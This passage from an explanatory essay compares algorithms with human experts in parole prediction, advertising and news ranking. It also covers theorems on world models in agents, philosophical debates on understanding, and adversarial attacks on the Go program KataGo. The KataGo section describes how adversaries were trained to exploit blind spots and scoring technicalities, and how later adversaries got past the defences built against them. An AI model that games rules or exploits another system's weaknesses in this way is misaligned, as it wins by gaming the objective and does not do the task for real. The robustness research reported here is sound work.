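In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, and the formulas did at least as well in every one. Parole is a typical subject, and *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with the parole board in Pennsylvania. An official can read a prisoner's file and form an overall impression, while a formula might give fixed numbers of points for earlier convictions and broken prison rules and add them up.

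Later reviews covered many more studies. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) examined 136 comparisons and found that formulas almost always equalled or beat human judgement. In a preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of the 136 studies had favoured the clinician. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a statistical summary of studies on health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

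This record is unusually consistent, but the typical advantage is small. In more than half of the studies, the formula was not substantially better. Beating an expert in this way also doesn't take much intelligence. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that even formulas with randomly chosen weights could do better than experts, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. Unlike a formula, a person may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next.

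People also did most of the work behind the formulas. Researchers decided which facts mattered, interviewers or clinicians often collected them, and the formula only combined them. The feed score described earlier is a similar weighted sum, so we should expect software to be good at combining facts. The studies provide less evidence about tasks where nobody knows in advance which facts will matter, such as judging the importance of an unexpected news story.

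### Advertisements made by machines

Advertising allows a different test of judgement, in which a designer and a program each make a single picture for everybody. Several recent trials have run this test, with mixed results.

The largest gain comes from a system built by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura and described in their paper, *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*. The system combines an image generator with two models, one that predicts clicks and one that predicts whether a picture suits the brand, and it uses the results of live tests to improve its predictions. In an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, 0.98% of views led to a click, about one and a half times the 0.65% for a professional designer's pictures, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign*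 (2026). A rival AI system that aimed only for attractive pictures reached 0.78%. More of the lead over the designer therefore seems to come from predicting clicks than from producing attractive images.

Eighteen months later, the company tested the AI pictures again, without retraining the system, against its current human-made campaign. The AI pictures had a click rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the human-made ones, so their lead had shrunk from about 50% to about 4%. INFORMS presents this as proof that what the system had learned was durable. But the second test took place in a busy booking season and used different human work, so nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to the system's predictions becoming outdated. Both tests also involved only one company.

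Lee and colleagues ran a trial on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and in apps. Advertisements that AI created from scratch got up to 19% more clicks than those of human experts, according to NYU Stern. When AI only edited the experts' work, clicks did not improve significantly. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* shows some of the shampoo advertisements from the trial, including ones made from scratch in which the AI had changed the look of the product. Human designers working for a brand may not have that freedom, which could explain part of the gain.

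A much wider comparison found no overall advantage for AI. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied advertisements that the company Taboola placed on news sites. Those with AI images had a click rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for those with human-made images. But advertisers had chosen when to use AI, and some products attract more clicks than others regardless of who makes the image. The researchers therefore grouped 4,633 advertisements into sets that shared an advertiser, campaign and day and included both kinds of image. Within these sets, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

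Exner and colleagues found that AI images that did not look AI-generated got more clicks than human-made ones. *AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones* (Peruta, 2026), a study of 3,000 American consumers, found that AI advertisements did worse even when people could not tell the difference. The results may differ because the studies used different images, audiences or measures. The Taboola data also dates from the summer of 2023, and the image generator available on the platform, Stable Diffusion 2, was far weaker than current ones.

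People can usually share a task with a machine. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent, and asked each team to advertise a think tank's annual report. Teams with an AI agent made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, while teams of two people produced better images. The researchers then showed the advertisements about 4.9 million times on X, and the two kinds of team did about equally well overall at attracting customers.

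Another problem with live trials is that advertising platforms' software tries to show each version to the users most likely to respond to it, rather than to a random sample, as the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) explains. An AI picture may therefore get more clicks because it is better or because the platform found it a better audience. An advertiser may not care which, but the difference matters when comparing a machine's judgement with a designer's. Exner and colleagues consider the problem smaller on Taboola, which has less data about its users.

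### Advertisements targeted by machines

Companies also disagree about whether machines choose audiences better than marketers do. Meta's automated service, Advantage+, takes over decisions about budgets, designs and audiences. Meta reported that the service lowered the cost of each purchase by 12% compared with advertisers' usual campaigns in a study of 15 tests, according to PPC Land. Haus, a firm that sells advertising measurement, found from 640 tests on its own platform that 58% of brands got a better return when they ran their Meta campaigns manually, according to MediaCat's *Marketers best Meta’s black box, report shows*.

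Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, but they also measured different things. Meta measured the cost of purchases, while Haus measured *incremental* sales, those that would not have happened without the advertisement. Researchers can estimate incremental sales by withholding the advertisement from a random group and comparing what the two groups buy.

The two measures can rank campaigns differently. In an invented example, an automated campaign reaches 1,000 people, of whom 50 would have bought the product anyway, and 52 buy it. A manual campaign reaches 1,000 other people, of whom 10 would have bought it anyway, and 15 buy it. The automated campaign is credited with more purchases, but it caused only 2 of them, while the manual campaign caused 5. MediaCat suggests that something like this may explain the Haus result, with the algorithm too good at finding people who were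 about to buy.

The Haus data only partly test people against machines, because even in a manual campaign Meta's software decides which members of the chosen audience see each advertisement. The comparison is therefore between campaigns with more and less automation. The 58% is only a modest majority, so many brands did no worse by handing more of the work to the software.

### Where the advantage comes from

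A system might outperform a person because it has more data about each user, can make a separate choice for each one, gets constant feedback, or judges the same facts better. The trials provide much more evidence about some of these explanations than others.

Personal data is the best-supported explanation. In the German experiment, the same algorithm did worse than people when users' histories were short and better once they had grown. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data* (2022) isolates the effect of data more directly, in an experiment with hundreds of thousands of advertisers on Meta. It compared ordinary targeting with targeting that did the same job but could not use records of what people do on other companies' sites and apps. Without those records, the median cost of gaining one extra customer would rise 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19.

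No editor could make as many choices as these systems do. The German site had at least 430,000 visitors even on a quiet day. An editor who spent 30 seconds choosing an article for each of them would need about 3,600 hours, which is a day's work for 450 people. The comparison with Netflix's popularity list gives some idea of how much individual choices help, but those choices also require personal data, so the 12% combines the effects of individual choice and personal data.

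A trial of video advertisements in India comes closer to isolating individual choice. Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor sent over 21,000 customers of an online shop (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) a video in which an AI avatar spoke a personal message, a generic video, or a personalised picture. The personal videos got 6.5% more clicks than the generic one and 9.4% more than the pictures. A human presenter could have recorded any one message, but filming thousands would have cost far too much. The trial shows that personal messages help, but not whether a person would have delivered them better.

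The coding mistake at the German site is the clearest evidence on feedback. The algorithm kept its old data and could still choose stories for each reader, and lost only the daily updates on what that reader had clicked. Without those updates, it went from outperforming the editors to doing worse than them within six days. Editors get feedback too, since they can see which stories are popular, but they do not get a separate update for every reader.

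Better judgement is harder to establish. The studies comparing formulas with experts isolate it best, and they show that formulas are modestly better at combining facts that people have already selected. In the German experiment, the algorithm lost to the editor when it had only general data, which suggests its judgement of the news was no better than the editor's and probably worse. The advertising trials come closest to testing creative judgement, but the system with the largest gain also learned from live results. To separate judgement from the other advantages, researchers could give editors and an algorithm the same click histories for a few hundred readers, have both choose an article for each reader, and compare their choices.

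## What does a system have to know about the world to pursue one objective well?

A system that reliably raises a score must contain some information about the world, since otherwise its choices would do no better than random ones, but how much it needs is less obvious. A ranker might manage with a long list of which posts suit which readers, or it might need a *world model*, meaning information from which one could predict the effects of the system's actions on its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people apply the term to learned simulators, video generators and even rules for choosing actions, and that a system can learn to act without building an explicit model. For simplified environments, several theorems now state precisely how much a system must know, and this depends less on how skilled the system is than on the variety of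 goals and conditions it has to handle.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title were right, any ranker that controlled clicks well would contain a model of its users.

But according to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby count this pairing of states with actions as a model, even if the action is the same in every state. For example, if the best way to keep the water level in a tank steady is to leave a valve half open, the valve counts as a model of the tank even though it never responds to the water.

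*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) adds that the original 1970 theorem covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complicated. Its version covers all good regulators but allows trivial models, and it treats a model as part of a stance that an observer may choose to take. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects that the 1970 theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. The 1970 theorem therefore gives almost no reason to expect a feed ranker to contain a model.

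### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead ask what an outsider could work out about an environment purely from the choices of an agent that does well in it.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a *transition probability*. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of all the transition probabilities, with a limit on how wrong they can be.

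A goal is a series of steps that the agent must complete in order, and its *depth*, n, is the number of steps. A cleaning robot that must clean the kitchen, clean the living room, and then return to its charger has a goal of depth 3. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine or by fetching an engineer.

The *failure rate*, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 achieves it at least 40% of the time.

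Theorem 1 concerns an agent that keeps within failure rate δ on every goal up to depth n. From its choices alone, one can calculate an estimate of each transition probability whose error is at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

| Transition probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
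| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal a lot if it attempts long enough goals. At depth 501, an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals as much as a perfect agent does at depth 51.

The last row shows that agents may know little about rare events, since the error of 0.02 is twice the probability, P = 0.01. Engagement with recommended posts is usually at least this rare, so this is the range that matters for a feed. At this probability, the formula guarantees an error below a tenth of P only when the goals reach a depth of nearly 20,000.

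**How choices reveal probabilities.** The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a video app can show a cooking video to a viewer who has just opened it, and the viewer watches to the end 30% of the time. An investigator does not know this figure, but can set the agent goals and watch its first move. Each goal offers two ways to succeed:

- start with a cooking video, and then have the viewer finish at most k of the next ten cooking videos
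- start with a news clip, and then have the viewer finish more than k of the next ten cooking videos

The first move commits the agent to one option, so a perfect agent always starts with the one more likely to succeed. The investigator raises k one step at a time. When k is 2, there is a 38% chance of at most two finished videos and a 62% chance of more, so a perfect agent starts with the news clip. When k is 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it starts with the cooking video. The switch at three out of ten gives an estimate of 0.3. The investigator can then do the same for every other state, action and result.

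A less capable agent may miss the right switching point, but only by a little. If its failure rate is 0.4, its chance of success must be at least 60% of the best available. It could switch early, when k is 2, because its 38% chance of success would be just over 60% of the best available, 62%. It could not switch when k is 1, where the chances are 15% and 85%, or wait until k is 4. Its choices would therefore give an estimate of either 0.2 or 0.3. A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, with one step for the first move and two for each attempt, so a goal of depth 51 allows 25 attempts.

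Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error fell from 0.171, for the least-trained agents and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, for the most-trained agents and goals of depth 200 or more. More training accounted for most of the improvement. For agents with 500 steps of training, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155.

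Every agent failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked as long as the average failure rate was low. But Richens and colleagues had built each agent around an explicit world model, so the test shows that an outsider can recover an existing model. It provides little evidence about whether agents of other designs would develop one.

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that do, if their failure rate is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose its first move would still have at least half the best available chance of success on any either-or goal of this kind, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker for randomised agents.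 With P at 0.5 and 25 attempts, the largest possible error for a perfect agent rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, each with only two acceptable sequences of steps, are enough to recover the probabilities.

The result holds even when the agent sees only part of its environment, including the case in which all states look identical. The agent does not need to know where it is, because it only has to judge at the start which option is more likely to succeed and can then wander at random until it has made all its attempts.

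This works because the goals refer to the true states. If they refer instead to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, an optimal agent needs no information about the transition probabilities. Rankers are usually closer to the second case, because platforms define their objectives by recorded behaviour such as clicks rather than by hidden states such as a user's mood. The extension therefore doesn't guarantee that a ranker contains information about moods.

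### A ranker that pursues the next click

A *myopic* system selects each action only for its immediate result. For example, a ranker is myopic if it puts the post most likely to be clicked at the top and ignores what the user does afterwards.

Theorem 1 has no useful implications for myopic agents, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate result for them. According to Theorem 2, an investigator cannot narrow down any transition probability from an optimal myopic agent's choices, even if the agent can pursue every possible immediate goal. The agent only has to know which action is best. For example, if it is choosing between two posts, it should show the one more likely to be clicked, whether the chances are 2% and 1% or 60% and 30%. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability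 from 0 to 1.

A next-click ranker pursues just one of these immediate goals, so its choices reveal no more than those of the agent in the theorem. It could do its job perfectly with a list of posts in the right order for each kind of user.

A system may have a world model even if it does not need one. X's Phoenix model predicts the probability of each reaction to a post. These probabilities describe the immediate effect of showing the post, so they count as a world model, though one that predicts only one step ahead. They also let X change the weight it gives each reaction without retraining Phoenix, which would be impossible if the model had learned only the final order of posts.

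A system that runs advertising auctions needs more than a ranking of click probabilities, even though it also looks only one step ahead. In the auction described earlier, the $0.50 bid beats the $2.00 bid only if its advertisement is more than four times as likely to get a click, so the system must know the approximate ratio of the two probabilities. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which covers goals that an agent either achieves or misses, with no prices attached. If the bids vary, an investigator could find the bid at which one advertisement starts to beat the other and calculate the ratio from it.

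### A ranker trained for long-term retention

A platform could instead train its ranker to maximise the chance that each user is still visiting in three months. An infuriating post might get a click today but help drive the user away next month, so this ranker has to account for delayed effects.

Theorem 1 does not apply to this ranker, even though the ranker's objective is long-term. The theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals on request, and this ranker has only one, so an investigator can't change the goal and see how its choices respond. The setting also violates two of the theorem's other assumptions. Some users delete their accounts and never return, so the system cannot get from every state to every other, and people's tastes change, so the probabilities are not fixed.

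Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, studied agents with a single fixed objective. They imagine an investigator who starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities and then learns which policy is optimal. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The information the investigator gains is exactly

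number of states × log₂(number of actions)

bits. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ possible policies, or about 95 trillion. Each is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments, because relabelling the actions turns an environment that suits one policy into an environment that suits another. Learning which policy is optimal therefore rules out all but one part in 95 trillion, which is about 46 bits.

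This is a large reduction, but describing the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so it averages about a fortieth of a bit for each. The bits record which action is best in each state, and any single transition probability could still be almost anything.

An optimal policy contains the same amount of information whether the agent maximises its reward over the indefinite future or over a single step, provided that in the one-step case the agent might start in any state. A longer horizon does change what the information is about, since the best post for retention depends on what happens over several months.

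A retention ranker can find good actions without a model of why they work. If users stay longer when they get fewer notifications in their first week, the ranker can learn this from averages, whether notifications annoy users or drain their phone batteries. A model could still help. Richens and colleagues mention that agents with explicit models can learn from less experience, which is a considerable advantage when each trial takes three months.

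The calculation by Harwood and colleagues applies only to policies that are exactly optimal, use no memory and never act at random. No real ranker meets these conditions, and Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy contains. Theorem 1 would become more relevant if the company started giving its ranker many different goals, such as winning back a lapsed user and then getting that user to post twice.

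### A system that must keep working when users change

A system can need much more knowledge to pursue a single objective under many different conditions. A *distribution shift* is a change between the conditions a system was trained in and those it meets in use. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that a system that copes with enough of these shifts must have learned a causal model, meaning information about which factors affect which others and how strongly.

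An invented example shows why causes matter. A platform has 1,000 users. Of the 250 who follow a football club's account, 200 enjoy football, as do 100 of the other 750. The feed can show each user either a football post, which gets a click from anyone who enjoys football, or a news post, which gets a click half the time. The policy that gets the most clicks is to show football to followers and news to everyone else.

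The platform then makes every user follow the club. If following the club makes people enjoy football, 80% of users will now click on football posts, and the feed should show those posts to everybody. If people follow the club because they already enjoy football, tastes have not changed, so only 30% will click on football posts and the feed should show everybody the news. Both explanations fit the original records equally well, so a system can't be sure of making the right choice unless it knows which explanation is true.

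Richens and Everitt generalise this to a large class of changes. They assume that the system learns what has changed but is not retrained, and that its score stays close to the best possible after every such change. In almost all environments, an outsider could then use the system's choices to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score, including factors the system never observes directly. The model is exact if the choices are perfect, and for small shortfalls its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

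The proof again uses the point at which a choice switches. Suppose that people follow the club because they enjoy football. The investigator makes everyone enjoy football with probability q, and otherwise simply makes everyone follow the club. The chance of a click on a football post is then q + (1 − q) × 0.3, which equals the news post's 50% when q is 2/7. An investigator who sees the system switch from news to football at that point can work backwards to the 0.3.

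Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor cannot relearn the job by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To assess these patients well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do equally well.

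Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to handle new conditions than to handle new goals. An agent that knows all the transition probabilities in its present environment can plan for any goal there. But it generally cannot tell from those probabilities which of two simultaneous factors causes the other, and it may need to know this once someone interferes with one of them.

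The causal result assumes that the system's decisions do not affect the environment. This is reasonable for predicting whether someone will click on a post, but not for a recommender feed that gradually changes what its users enjoy. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to series of decisions in which actions do affect the environment.

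The second limit is that the result excludes retraining, which most rankers use to keep up with change. Without fresh data, the German news site's algorithm lost its lead over the editors. It also did relatively worse when the news was surprising, so its success is not evidence of causal understanding.

Users' habits also change without anyone telling the system. Yamin and colleagues study an agent that has to detect such changes from its own experience. They consider two situations that look the same at some point but require different actions. For example, a user who opens the app at nine in the evening may want entertainment one week and election news the next. A system that does well in both weeks must have something different in its memory each week.

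They also calculate how large the difference must be. Suppose the right action is worth 0.1 more than the wrong one, the system always reaches the point of decision, and its total score is within 0.01 of the best possible. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the contents of its memory in the two situations must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The system still needs far less than a world model. It has to tell the two weeks apart, but it does not need to know how users would respond to every post in each.

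### Having a model and using it

These theorems concern information that an outsider could recover from a system's choices. Richens and colleagues stress that Theorem 1 proves that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions. An investigator could extract the transition probabilities from it, although the system would only be looking up answers. To find out whether a system uses a model, researchers have to examine its internal workings, as some have done with networks that play board games.

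Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of having learned a causal model. This is close to what we have called causal understanding, but it is not purposive understanding. Their theorem takes the score as given, and the model it guarantees covers only the factors that affect the score. If the score is clicks, and curiosity and vivid headlines lead to clicks, the model will include both. But a perfect causal model of a click can leave out whether the user was glad to have read the article, because that comes after the click. With a retention objective, the model would include the user's disappointment if disappointed users tend to leave, but only as one more cause of leaving.

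## Can a system beat experts without understanding what it is doing?

A giant table of precomputed moves would beat any chess champion, but few people would say that it understood chess. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to build such a table, so real programs need more sophisticated methods. Philosophers disagree about whether using them could amount to understanding. Board games are a good test of their views because nobody disputes the results and researchers can examine the winning program's network.

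### Competence without comprehension

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that great skill does not require understanding. He calls this *competence without comprehension*, and his main example is natural selection. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and their traits become more common. Over millions of years this process has produced eyes and wings, although nothing in it knows what an eye is for. Dennett compares it with the computers that Alan Turing described, which can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what a number is.

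Animals also behave in useful ways without knowing why. A cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest soon after hatching. This leaves all the food for the chick, but the chick doesn't need to know that reason. Dennett calls such reasons *free-floating rationales*, because they explain a behaviour even if nobody has ever thought of them. A feed ranker might learn to favour short videos late at night. The reason may be that tired people give up on long ones, but the ranker only needs the pattern in its data. On this view, a rising score is not in itself evidence that a system understands what it is doing.

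Dennett held that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of many competences, and he did not rule it out for machines. Natural selection produced people, who understand a good deal, without understanding anything itself. Its counterpart in machine learning is the training procedure, which adjusts a network to raise a score. The trained network might likewise comprehend something even if the procedure that produced it does not.

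### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other characters as instructed, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer is in the same position, because it also handles symbols only by their form.

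According to the *systems reply*, the person is only part of a system that includes the rule book and the notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally. The person would then be the whole system but still not know what any character meant. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *The Mind's I* (1981) that the story is persuasive only because it hides how enormous the task would be. Other defenders of the reply suggest that someone who managed it would have two separate bodies of knowledge, one of which they could not report in English. The dispute is over whether the person's own report settles the matter, and no experiment seems able to decide that.

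In a 1999 book review, *I Married a Computer*, Searle applied his Chinese room argument to Deep Blue. Someone who can't play chess follows rules for turning one set of symbols into another, and the symbols happen to stand for positions and moves. The room plays well, although the person inside doesn't know that the symbols represent a game. The same reasoning applies to a feed ranker and would apply to a program that could do everything people can, so it can't be used to distinguish narrow systems from general ones. It also can't be used to predict whether the room will blunder in an unusual position, because that depends on the rule book and not on what the person knows.

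### Understanding as a set of abilities

Other philosophers treat understanding as a group of abilities that people have to different degrees. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), connects understanding why something is true with being able to follow an explanation of it, explain it in one's own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. A Go player who understands why a group of stones is lost can explain the reason and recognise when a similar group with a different shape is also lost.

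A program might have some of these abilities and lack others, so this view gives no general answer for systems that only raise a score, and one has to test each ability separately. Predictive, causal and purposive understanding are also abilities, so experiments can provide evidence about them. Searle could accept the results of all these experiments and still deny that the program understands anything.

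### How an adversary beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and a player captures an enemy group by filling all of them. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

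David Wu's KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. A search then tries promising sequences of moves, and the number of *visits* measures how much the program searches before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, with the sole objective of beating KataGo. The adversary began with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it could query KataGo's network for the moves KataGo would probably make, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. Because a program that loses every game has little to learn from, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones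 as its win rate rose.

The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early and then passing too, which ended the game. KataGo had surrounded most of the board, but the scoring rules for computer Go gave it no points for areas where the adversary still had a few stones. Human players would normally agree that those stones were lost and remove them. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, using 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

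Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a much more damaging attack. The new adversary places some stones that look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of connected stones. The adversary meanwhile surrounds the ring from the outside. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one game in which this encirclement took more than 100 moves. A human player would see that the ring was in danger and rescue it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

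This *cyclic* adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary also won 72% of 50 games against the original program at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. Yet it loses to human amateurs, so it can't have won by being better at Go in general.

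Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, studied the games of the program that had discovered the attack and learned to carry it out without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine's wins show that the program had found a general strategy, not a lucky sequence of moves. Other people have since used the strategy against several other top programs.

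According to Wu, KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that works when the connections within a group branch like a tree, but fails when they form a loop. For example, a method that passes counts from each stone to its neighbours might count the same liberty twice in a ring. In the discussion *Go has been un-solved*, a commenter doubted that this fully explained the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, since the program fails specifically when there is a large loop.

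### Training a defence

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, and it won 47% of games even when the network used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In every case, they trained an adversary that won a large share of games with some form of the cyclic attack.

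| Defence | Games won by a newly trained cyclic adversary | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make the attack harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits.

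In each round of the nine-round defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it had practised on, but the next adversary usually found another variation. The variations differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it, but people find them all about equally easy to defend against. An adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds, and was trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096.

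KataGo used a convolutional network, which works mainly by combining information from neighbouring points, although Wu had added a way to gather information from the whole board at once. Wu had suggested that such a network might still learn a method of judging groups that works locally but fails on large ones. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top professionals but still lost to the cyclic attack. They suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, since a program that plays only against itself rarely encounters the rings of stones used in the attack.

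They also found a new weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. It then needs to capture a stone in return, but can't, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. An adversary using this attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though that network is already superhuman at 64.

### Developments since 2024

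*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers cut the cyclic attack's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. That result is for the original adversary, however, and newly trained adversaries defeated the earlier defences.

KataGo has improved too. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published in March 2026, Wu explains that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. But he considers the underlying problem "still unsolved". A ring can combine with different numbers of liberties, different kinds of eyes and several other groups in too many ways to cover with examples. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks as well. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports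 fewer misreadings in complicated fights in *Transformers are here*. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the new networks would do against an adversary trained to beat them.

In July 2026 KataGo lost an official match to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. KataGo was still the stronger player. According to 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin received a two-stone head start worth about 17 points and had five hours for each game, while KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. In that game Shin reduced the open space early and then protected his lead, which is a sound plan against any strong opponent. We can therefore learn from the win how large KataGo's advantage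 is in ordinary play, but little about its blind spots.

### What game-playing networks learn

Besides exposing KataGo's errors through attacks, researchers have looked inside game-playing networks to find out what they get right. Some of the clearest results come from Othello, where a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in about 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only lists of moves, not the board or the rules.

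The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. On games with that opening, the copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict the state of each square from the main network's internal activity. The probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when the main network was untrained.

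A successful probe shows that the network's internal activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore altered that activity so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. This worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe could read the board if it classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

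This is good evidence of causal understanding of the rules, because the network used the state of the board to work out which moves were legal. It had learned nothing about winning, since its training games were random. Its understanding of the rules may also be patchy. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sets out a harder test for networks of this kind, in which an opponent picks legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. One version of the opponent picks the move that makes the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the network depends on the board state that the probe reads, it should make more illegal moves against this opponent.

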